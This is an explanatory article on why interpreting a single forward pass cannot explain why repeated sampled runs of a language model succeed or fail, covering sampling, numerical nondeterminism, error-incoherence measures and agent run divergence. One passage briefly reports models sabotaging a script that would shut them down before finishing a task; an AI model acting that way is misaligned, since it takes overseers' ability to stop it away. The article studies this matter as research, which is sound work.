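# Why circuit analysis of a single prompt struggles to explain differences between a model's sampled runs

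## How a language model produces a run, and what circuit tools examine

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. In ordinary use, software picks each piece partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. One complete sampled output for a prompt is a *run*, also called a trajectory or rollout. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside such networks, has tools that trace why a network favours a certain next word in a certain text. It is less clear whether those tools can also explain why one run succeeds and another fails.

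Suppose a model attempts the same maths problem ten times and gets the correct answer in six runs. In one of the other four, it chooses an unworkable method in the first line. In two, it does well until a mistake near the end, and in the last it never gets close. Real runs vary in similar ways. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines 1,800 responses per model, an average of ten for each of 180 questions, and tracks the chance of a correct final answer over the course of each response. In some responses, that chance is high throughout. In others, it rises gradually, rises with a single step that accounts for at least half of the increase, or dips and recovers. In the rest, it reaches a high level but ends low, or never becomes high. Accuracy scores don't show most of this variation. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy can have markedly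 different mixtures of ways to succeed and fail.

All ten runs use the same network weights and begin with the same text, so any differences between them must arise later.

### From text to probabilities

The network processes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English a token is roughly a word, but tokens tend to be smaller in other languages. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title.

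Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then transforms these vectors step by step. A model might have 12 layers or 96, or more. The intermediate vectors are the network's activations. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

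P(token i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

where u_i is the logit of token i. One such computation, from a fixed text to a probability for every possible next token, is a *forward pass*.

Before picking a token, the software usually reshapes the distribution. One way is temperature, written τ, which divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin show the effect on the text "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of only four words:

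| Next word | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.23 |

A temperature τ below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As τ nears 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

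Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It is often combined with temperature. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that reason in text, uses a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. In the four-word example, that temperature gives probabilities of 51, 33, 11 and 5 per cent. The first three add up to just over 95 per cent, so top-p sampling discards the fourth word, "that", and rescales the others to 54 per cent for "all", 35 for "the" and 11 for "your".

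### From probabilities to a run

To write more than one token, the software draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The *prefix* is the prompt plus everything generated so far. If the first draw after "So long and thanks for" is "all", the next pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77. At τ = 1, the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

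The same multiplication covers a run of any length. Write x for the prompt and y_1, …, y_T for the tokens of the run. The chain rule of probability, with which Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out the task of modelling text, gives

P(y_1, …, y_T | x) = P(y_1 | x) · P(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · P(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor on the right comes from a separate forward pass, whose output the software adjusts using any temperature and top-p settings, so no single pass produces the whole product.

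For a long run the product is also tiny. If the tokens of a 1,000-token run each had a probability of 0.9, the run would have a probability of about 10^−46. The chance of one exact text is rarely of interest, then. What people want to explain is an *outcome*: a property of the finished run, such as whether its answer is wrong. Its probability is a sum over every run that has the property:

V_0 = Σ P(y | x), over all runs y with the outcome

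V_0 is the *outcome probability* at the start of the run. V_t is the corresponding sum over continuations of the prefix after t generated tokens.

The forward pass is deterministic. Phuong and Hutter give complete pseudocode for it, from the first vectors to the softmax, and no step uses a random number. The same weights and prefix therefore yield the same probabilities for the next token. Randomness enters only when a token is drawn from these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different runs.

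In practice this holds only up to numerical noise. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so two greedy runs of one prompt should match word for word. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models greedily, with identical settings, on 6,596 wordings of 902 grade-school maths problems. Between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the outcomes changed, about equally often in each direction, and the generated text changed too. The paper attributes this to nondeterminism in the software that runs the models. Presumably this can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The effect is small, but even a temperature of zero does not guarantee a repeatable run.

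### What the runs share

Most parts of the network process each position of the text separately. Jurafsky and Martin note that only attention takes in information from other positions. At each position, attention compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the positions it can read, turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors.

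Models that generate text from left to right use causal attention. A mask sets the comparison score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Every layer applies this mask, so later tokens never change the activations at earlier positions.

In all ten runs of the maths problem, successful or failed, the activations over the prompt are identical apart from numerical noise. They stay identical for as long as the runs sample the same tokens. The activations differ between runs only because the sampled tokens differ, so if one run continues with "all" and another with "the", their activations first differ at the position of that new token.

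An analysis of the prompt alone therefore describes something all ten runs share. It might well show why the problem is hard, or why the model gives two different first steps similar probabilities, but it cannot identify the run that will fail.

### Chain of thought

How far runs can drift apart depends partly on how many tokens the model writes between the prompt and the answer. Current models often write a great many as *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) follows chain of thought from a 2022 prompting technique, which substantially improved results on a range of reasoning tasks, to today's reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear right answer, such as maths problems or logic puzzles. The model generates long stretches of reasoning, and the training procedure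 rewards the ones that lead to a successful outcome.

The resulting texts can be very long. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* excluded responses of more than 600 steps from its analysis of such models, and this limit alone removed 19 per cent of the responses.

The model samples each token of its reasoning from a probability distribution, and every later forward pass takes that token as input. A poor choice of method in the second line can shape the remaining pages, or a later line may correct it. The forward pass behind that choice outputs a distribution over only the next token, so its output doesn't show which will happen.

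### Features, circuits, attribution graphs and patching

A *feature* is a direction in the network's internal activity that often matches a concept people can name. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer features to single neurons because, they argue, many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network, either a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations at some point in the model, or a transcoder, which imitates one of the model's components. Both have many candidate features and express the activity as a sum of the few that are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder has 30 million features, of which on the order of a hundred are active at any token position.

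A *circuit* is a set of features and the ways they interact to produce an output. A description of a circuit is a causal claim, for example that one feature helps switch on another, which raises the score of a certain token.

An *attribution graph* shows such a circuit for one target token on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the scores of candidate next tokens, and error terms for what the features fail to reconstruct. Its edges are the linear effects of nodes on each other. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for putting that word's first letter in the right place, then to a feature that promotes "DAG" and to the score of "DAG" itself. A different prompt,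 or a different target token on the same prompt, needs a new graph.

*Activation patching* tests how an internal activation affects a network's output. A researcher runs the network on two texts, copies an activation from one forward pass into the other, and measures how the output changes. Suppose the second text names the "National Medical Analytics Group". If the activation at "Medical" carries the word's initial letter, copying it to the position of "Digital" in the first text's forward pass should lower the score of "DAG" and raise that of "MAG".

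### A distribution over tokens and a distribution over texts

Each of these tools examines the forward pass on a fixed text and explains a distribution over next tokens. The variation between ten runs comes from a distribution over whole texts. The claim to be tested is that explaining the next-token distribution for a fixed text does not amount to explaining the distribution over whole texts.

Macar and colleagues write that, for models that do not reason in text, one can understand the computation as deterministic pathways through a single forward pass. Reasoning models sample from a distribution of possible trajectories. They conclude that interpreting such a model from a single chain of thought is "fundamentally inadequate", and they study the distribution by regenerating the text from chosen points.

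Their distinction between models with and without a chain of thought is a little too sharp, because a model without one also samples its answer. The relevant difference is how many sampling steps separate the prompt from the outcome. If the outcome is just the next token, such as a yes or no, the forward pass on the prompt directly computes its probability, so a good explanation of that pass also explains V_0.

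When a run involves another choice before its outcome, the forward pass on the prompt no longer gives the probability of that outcome. Suppose a model starts with method A in 60 per cent of runs and method B in the other 40. Method A leads to the correct answer 90 per cent of the time and method B only 20 per cent, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If a single token settles the choice of method, the forward pass on the prompt outputs the 0.6 and the 0.4, but the 0.9 and the 0.2 depend on later passes over text the model has not yet generated.

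A defender of circuit analysis could reply that every factor in the product formula comes from a forward pass, so explaining every pass would seem to explain the run, and explaining enough runs would seem to explain the whole distribution. This argument needs a proper test, but the dispute would matter little in practice if models mostly made the same mistakes on every run, because any run a researcher examined would contain them.

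## How much of a model's error changes from run to run

Some of a model's errors recur on every run of a prompt, while others appear only on some runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from a research fellowship at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They wanted to find out whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their measurements also give a rough idea of how much variation between runs there is to explain.

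### Splitting error into bias and variance

The bias-variance decomposition splits a predictor's error into two parts. In the textbook version, a researcher trains a model many times with different data or random seeds. Bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and run it repeatedly on the same task. They average over the random draws during sampling and, in some experiments, over changes to the prompt.

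Suppose a model answers a prompt wrongly on 40 per cent of runs. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the target is 1 and the average score is 0.6. The squared error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or 0.40 on average. The bias is the gap between the average score and the target, 0.4, and its square is 0.16. The variance is the average squared distance of the runs from 0.6, which is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The two parts add up to the whole:

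0.40 = 0.16 + 0.24

*Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error, which here is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors on every run, and 1 if the errors come entirely from variation between runs.

For a single yes/no outcome, this ratio is one minus the error rate, so it adds no new information. If the outcome is a wrong answer with probability V_0, the error is V_0, the squared bias is V_0² and the variance is V_0(1 − V_0). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of 1 − V_0.

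The ratio becomes informative over a set of prompts, where the paper divides the total variance by the total error. A model that fails on 55 per cent of runs for each of two prompts has an error-incoherence of 0.45. If it always fails on one prompt and fails on 10 per cent of runs for the other, its average error rate is the same, but its error-incoherence is only 0.08. When each run is scored as a success or a failure, error-incoherence is the chance that rerunning the prompt from a randomly chosen failed run produces a success.

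This applies most directly to the paper's metric for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in real software. Each run passes or fails each of a task's unit tests, so error-incoherence equals one minus the error rate for each individual test, though not for a whole set of tests.

### The version for multiple-choice questions

For multiple-choice questions, the main metric uses probabilities. Let f be the distribution over the answer options that one run produces. Its cross-entropy error is −log f(correct), which is small if the run gives the correct option a high probability. The average of this error over runs splits into

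E[−log f(correct)] = −log f̄(correct) + E[D_KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here f̄ is the geometric mean of the runs' distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the sum of f̄(c) · log(f̄(c)/f(c)) over the options c. The first term on the right is the bias part and the second is the variance.

For example, on a question with two options, one run might give the correct option a probability of 0.9 and another might give it 0.5. The average error, using natural logarithms, is 0.40. The rescaled geometric mean gives the correct option 0.75, so the bias part is −log 0.75 = 0.29. The remaining 0.11 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.28.

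The results are odder when each run outputs just one letter. The run's distribution then puts all the probability on one option, and the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the paper adds a constant of 10^−12 to each probability. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the geometric mean then ends up almost entirely on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias nearly vanishes and error-incoherence is close to 1, however rarely the model errs. In the example with 40 per cent wrong answers, the KL version gives almost exactly 1 instead of 0.6.

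Graham and colleagues used the paper's code to score made-up sets of nine answers to a question with three options. The last column of the table also gives the squared-error version for the same answers, computed over all three options.

| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, KL | Error-incoherence, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
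| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest incoherence score under both versions. This is a strange use of the word "incoherent", but it fits the definition because the model's only error departs from its usual behavior. The KL version gives nearly the same score to a model that is right only four times out of nine.

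How much this matters depends on the experiment. In the main results for the commercial models, each run had to state a probability for every option, so the models could express uncertainty. The open-weight models, which provide most of the evidence about model size, answered with single letters. Hägele and colleagues also computed a squared-error version and report the same qualitative patterns.

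### What the experiments repeated

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also worked on 500 SWE-bench tasks. Each question had at least 30 samples. In a check with 100 samples per question, the averages over all of GPQA stabilised after around 30 samples, but the estimates for individual questions did not necessarily stabilise.

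For SWE-bench and the safety questions, the researchers ran the same prompt again. For GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the few-shot examples, which are the questions and answers that come before the real question. They used ten random sets of examples for each question and drew three samples per set. The forward pass over the prompt differed between sets, so part of the measured variance comes from different inputs.

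*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to separate differences between questions from differences between repeated answers to one question. The same method works for prompts that contain different sets of examples. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time with half of the sets and 30 per cent of the time with the others. Its overall error rate is 40 per cent and its variance is 0.24. The variance between runs of one prompt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, an average of 0.15. The remaining 0.09 is the variance between the sets' average scores.

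The published error-incoherence for GPQA and MMLU combines the variance from sampling with the variance from changing the few-shot examples. A smaller experiment suggests that sampling can contribute more than changes to the prompt. Graham and colleagues asked models 20 factual questions in three framings each, such as with a promised tip or a threat, and took 20 samples per framing. Wherever the answers varied appreciably, the variation within a framing was several times the variation due to the framing. But new few-shot examples could have a larger effect than a promised tip, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the variance on GPQA and MMLU comes from sampling alone.

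### Longer runs have less consistent errors

The most robust finding by Hägele and colleagues is that error-incoherence is higher on questions that produce longer runs. They grouped questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, or by its number of actions in SWE-bench, and found this pattern in all the settings they tested. For Qwen3, both the level of error-incoherence and its rise with length were nearly identical across model sizes, although the larger models were more accurate. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample of a question about being disconnected.

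Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so this comparison does not separate length from difficulty. Greater difficulty alone would not explain the SWE-bench result, because by the formula above, a test that fails more often has a lower error-incoherence, yet error and error-incoherence rose together. The variance must also have risen, so many of the additional failures were on tests that the same model passed in other runs.

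To control for difficulty, the researchers also compared runs of the same question. They split each question's samples at the median length and computed error-incoherence for each half. Error-incoherence was substantially higher among the longer samples on both GPQA and SWE-bench, while accuracy was similar.

Long reasoning does not necessarily cause the variation. Commercial models have a setting that limits how much they reason, and raising the limit improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A run may instead become long because the model has not settled on an approach, which could also make its answer less predictable.

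The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The result would then reflect the questions and not any tendency of the models, and the median split can't rule this out. The correlation holds even if this explanation is right, though, and it matters for circuit analysis because a single failed run is least representative of the others where there is the most text between prompt and answer.

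### Larger models and a synthetic optimizer

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though they call the upward trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise.

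The paper's abstract emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argues that this emphasis is selective. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups, and some of the other upward slopes look like noise. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the paper's three settings, and that greater intelligence does not reliably reduce it.

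However, neither of those settings involves running the same prompt repeatedly. One is a survey in which some participants ranked 60 entities, including animals, people, organisations and AI models, by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The other is a synthetic experiment with small networks.

In the synthetic experiment, the researchers trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function, in this case a four-dimensional quadratic. In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its previous output as the next input. Larger networks ended closer to the minimum, and their bias fell faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size. The networks used greedy decoding, so all the variance comes from differences between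 starting points. The experiment shows how errors can grow when a network uses its own outputs as inputs, but it provides no direct evidence about sampling.

Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the benchmark results with four other measures, using the original data from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They calculated the entropy of each model's answers, how often two samples disagreed, how often a sample differed from the model's most common answer, and how often the model got wrong a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest.

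The two analyses are compatible. With single-letter answers, the KL version of error-incoherence is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of 100 questions, and is wrong on 30 per cent of runs for 20 others. Out of every 100 answers, 46 are wrong and 6 differ from the usual answer, so error-incoherence is about 0.13. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to only 5 questions, and is wrong on 20 per cent of runs for 20 others. Out of every 100 answers, 9 are wrong and 4 differ from the usual answer, so error-incoherence is higher, at about 0.44, even though the larger model changes its answer less often.

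Larger models may vary less from run to run, but their failures may also become harder to study from a single run, because the mistakes that disappear as models grow are the ones they make every time.

### Averaging several runs

To test the effect of combining several runs, the researchers took 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged the answer probabilities within groups of E samples. The variance between groups fell as 1/E, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging four runs of the earlier example would reduce the variance from 0.24 to 0.06, the error from 0.40 to 0.22, and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27.

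Any average of independent samples has this property, so the result provides little information about how the model works. It does confirm that averaging can remove the variance. As Hägele and colleagues note, averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions and try again.

### Objections to the ratio

Much of the criticism on LessWrong concerns what the ratio means for AI risk. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is very high, but it could still pursue harmful goals. If the second number is read as squared bias, the squared-error formula gives these values for any outcome that goes wrong on one run in a thousand. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be preferable, because its bad behaviour would not be consistent between runs. He also stressed that the ratio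 describes the composition of errors, not how often they occur.

The objection is strong for safety, where even one failure in a thousand can be serious, but weaker for a study of differences between runs. In RobertM's example, almost every failed run would succeed on a second attempt. The ratio correctly reflects this, though it has to appear alongside the error rate.

The name caused some of the confusion. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses only the word "incoherence", which many readers took to mean muddled thinking or a lack of stable goals. In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term for what they studied. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as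 inconsistent.

Runs can also vary for innocent reasons, and Graham and colleagues point to ambiguity and indifference. In one experiment, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they had finished a task. In later work, this largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, which suggests that the models had interpreted an ambiguous instruction differently from one sample to the next. A model with no preference between two options may also pick either one. Both causes matter less on questions with one right answer than on the safety questions.

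Finally, a single variance figure combines failures that have little in common. An agent may lose track of an instruction from the start of a long task, fail to check a fact it could have looked up, or notice a conflict between two aims and resolve it badly. Any of these can happen on some runs and not others, in which case it counts as variance. A better formula would not solve this problem, because the decomposition uses only the outcomes and so cannot distinguish two causes that produce the same pattern of outcomes.

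### More recent models

The models in these experiments are more than a year old. To test newer ones, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions about matters such as medical emergencies and sampled 20 answers to each. A judge model sorted the answers to each question into mutually contradictory positions. Answers from the 16 commercial models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, fell into an average of only about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

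On longer tasks, by contrast, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. One sign of this inconsistency is the gap between the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds and the chance that all of them do. For three independent runs with a 60 per cent success rate, those chances are 94 and 22 per cent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), citing work by Rabanser and colleagues, reports that consistency on agent benchmarks has improved more slowly than accuracy.

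Recent models therefore rarely give contradictory answers to short, clear questions, but they still succeed on some runs of a long task and fail on others. As runs get longer, it becomes less safe to assume that one failure is typical of the others.

### The missing mechanism

None of these measurements shows why the runs differ. Hägele and colleagues examined the reasoning itself only briefly, counting how often "Wait" appeared, since the word can signal that a model is correcting itself. They found no clear relation between its frequency and error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU error-incoherence was higher where the word was more frequent. They suggest that variance typically accumulates over a run unless something corrects it, but write that they "do not experimentally or theoretically explore the specific mechanisms" by which error-incoherence increases with length.

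## Where repeated runs separate and how the difference grows

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance accumulates over a run. The most obvious source of that variance is the random draw that picks each token. But two runs can also separate when tokens are picked without a random draw, and an agent that uses tools can take the same action twice and get different results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts these causes by the part of the system where they arise.

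### The draw of each token

To draw a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as wide as that token's probability. It then generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. Hydari and Iqbal's example is a customer-support agent that can look up an order (probability 0.64), escalate the case (0.20), ask for clarification (0.14) or deny the request (0.02). With the segments in that order, 0.50 leads to a lookup and 0.70 to an escalation.

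The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a chosen value called the seed. If the seed, weights, text, settings and numerical conditions stay the same, the run repeats exactly.

The random number generator's output doesn't depend on the order or the customer. If one run escalates the case and another looks up the order, the immediate reason is a different random number, which came from outside the network. A circuit can explain why the model gave escalation a probability of one fifth, and later forward passes can show what followed from escalating, but no analysis of the network can explain why the generator produced 0.70.

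### Rounding at temperature 0

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but its runs can still differ because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1008, which it rounds to 1010. A forward pass contains a huge number of such sums, and the software doesn't always add the terms in the same order.

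Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the varying order of additions in language models to changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's result depends slightly on how many other people are using the server. The paper rejects the common explanation that the order varies because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work at unpredictable times. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same result each time.

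Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used replacement code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

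This code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a speed test with a smaller model. Developers have since built on the method, for example in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, an alternative with less overhead that generates text at full speed, checks it, and redoes any part that fails. Engineers therefore have ways to remove numerical differences between runs, but most runs that a researcher collects from a commercial service will still contain them.

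A rounding error changes the text only if two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example from two greedy runs. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent. They tested models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used a common 16-bit number format, its outputs diverged across these combinations on over 90 per cent of a set of maths problems. With 32-bit numbers, they diverged on 2.2 per cent.

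The differences also affected accuracy. On 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. For two models that do not write long reasoning, it was under 2 points. The 9-point figure is a much larger effect than in the greedy reruns of grade-school problems, where only about 2 per cent of outcomes changed. But those reruns kept the settings the same, while Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the hardware and let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens.

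### Identical text, different internal state

Many current models are mixtures of experts. In some of their layers, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the model adds up their outputs. Runs can therefore also differ because the outputs are added in a different order, which changes the rounding, or because a rounding error changes which expert the router picks when two have nearly equal scores.

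Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, changed only the order in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds its experts' outputs, at a single layer for a single token. The model sends each token to six experts, whose outputs can be added in 720 orders. Swapping the first two terms makes no difference, which leaves 360 distinct calculations. In the main experiments, the software rounded the running total to 16 bits after every addition. For a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend called yesterday", 202 of the 360 calculations led to a story about layoffs at the friend's company, 113 to a story about the company hiring, and 45 to something else.

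Zhu then picked ten of the calculations at random, five from each kind of story, and ran each twice for 64 tokens. The two runs in each pair matched token for token. Fixing the order of addition left no randomness, so the order alone caused the different stories.

The change did not have to show in the text immediately. A model stores attention keys and values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In one altered run of another prompt, about 131,000 of 5.9 million stored numbers differed from the normal run, although both runs chose the same next token. When Zhu added exactly these differences to the normal run's stored state, that run reproduced the altered run over seven more tokens, including every recorded layer state and every choice of experts. Two runs can therefore have identical text so far and still be about to separate. In a wider test of 50 prompts, the texts differed for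 12 prompts after 8 tokens, 24 after 16 and 36 after 32.

These results don't show how often such differences occur in practice, because the wider test used the order of addition that disturbed the internal state most. When Zhu kept the running total at 32 bits, as this model's software normally does, changing the order had no effect in any of 192 trials. The experiment does show that on some hardware a prefix fixes the next-token distribution only approximately. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small error can be enough to change which one is chosen.

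### Agents and their surroundings

In each round of an agent's run, the model writes some text, the surrounding software interprets it as an action, such as a search or a command, and the result becomes part of the next prefix. Hydari and Iqbal write this result as a function of both the action and the current state of the environment. If a database entry changes or a web service times out, two runs with identical text up to that point receive different results. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, although a researcher can replay recorded results.

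*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary when they repeat the same tasks. It tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's actions and return the results. Each combination attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs.

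In each of the 12 configurations, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. This range understates how much results on single tasks vary, because gains and losses across the 500 tasks largely cancel out. One configuration, with the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 per cent on all five. So for about 37 per cent of tasks, five attempts would typically include both a success and a failure.

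At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the scores stayed the same or rose in every comparison, although ten scores are too few to establish a rise. Temperature 0 can also change the average result, so greedy runs are not simply typical runs with the noise removed. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature and only 20.4 per cent at temperature 0.

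Pairs of runs usually separated within the first 1 per cent of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference was at token 5 with sampling and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at tokens 9 and 32, respectively.

Sampled runs almost always separate early. Suppose that at each position one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. Two runs pick the same token with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so more than half of all pairs have separated by the fourth token. Pairs that both succeed separate just as early, so the first difference between a successful run and a failed one is a poor guide to what caused the failure.

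Bjarnason and colleagues describe one pair of runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to make the Paginator class in the web framework Django work with Python's standard way of looping over items. The runs shared their first 93 tokens. At token 94, one began "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first then searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

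Neither run had used a tool before this split, so the environment cannot have caused it. The likely cause is a rounding difference at a near-tie. It is harder to establish whether the wording at token 94 also caused the failure. Bjarnason and colleagues say that the small difference cascaded into opposite outcomes. The different searches make this plausible, but one run from each side can't show it. Perhaps half of all runs that begin "Let me search" also succeed, and this one failed because of a later mistake. We would need to estimate the chance of failure after each wording to find out.

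### Changing the number of actions

The agent runs in that study were long, averaging about 31 tool calls. Testing whether length itself makes runs less repeatable requires changing the length while keeping the task the same. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) did this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, while studying whether agents act the same way in different languages. They told two models to take at most two actions, at least five, or at least eight, and ran each task twice at temperature 0. The software recorded the models' tool calls but never carried them out, so changes in the environment could not affect the runs.

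The agreement score for two runs is twice the number of matched actions in their sequences, divided by the total number of actions in both runs. Identical sequences score 1, but even runs on different tasks score about 0.56 on average.

| Instruction | Gemma-3-27B: mean actions | Gemma-3-27B: agreement | Qwen3-235B: mean actions | Qwen3-235B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 actions | 2.9 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
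| At least 5 actions | 6.3 | 0.88 | 5.7 | 0.98 |
| At least 8 actions | 9.1 | 0.82 | 8.7 | 0.97 |

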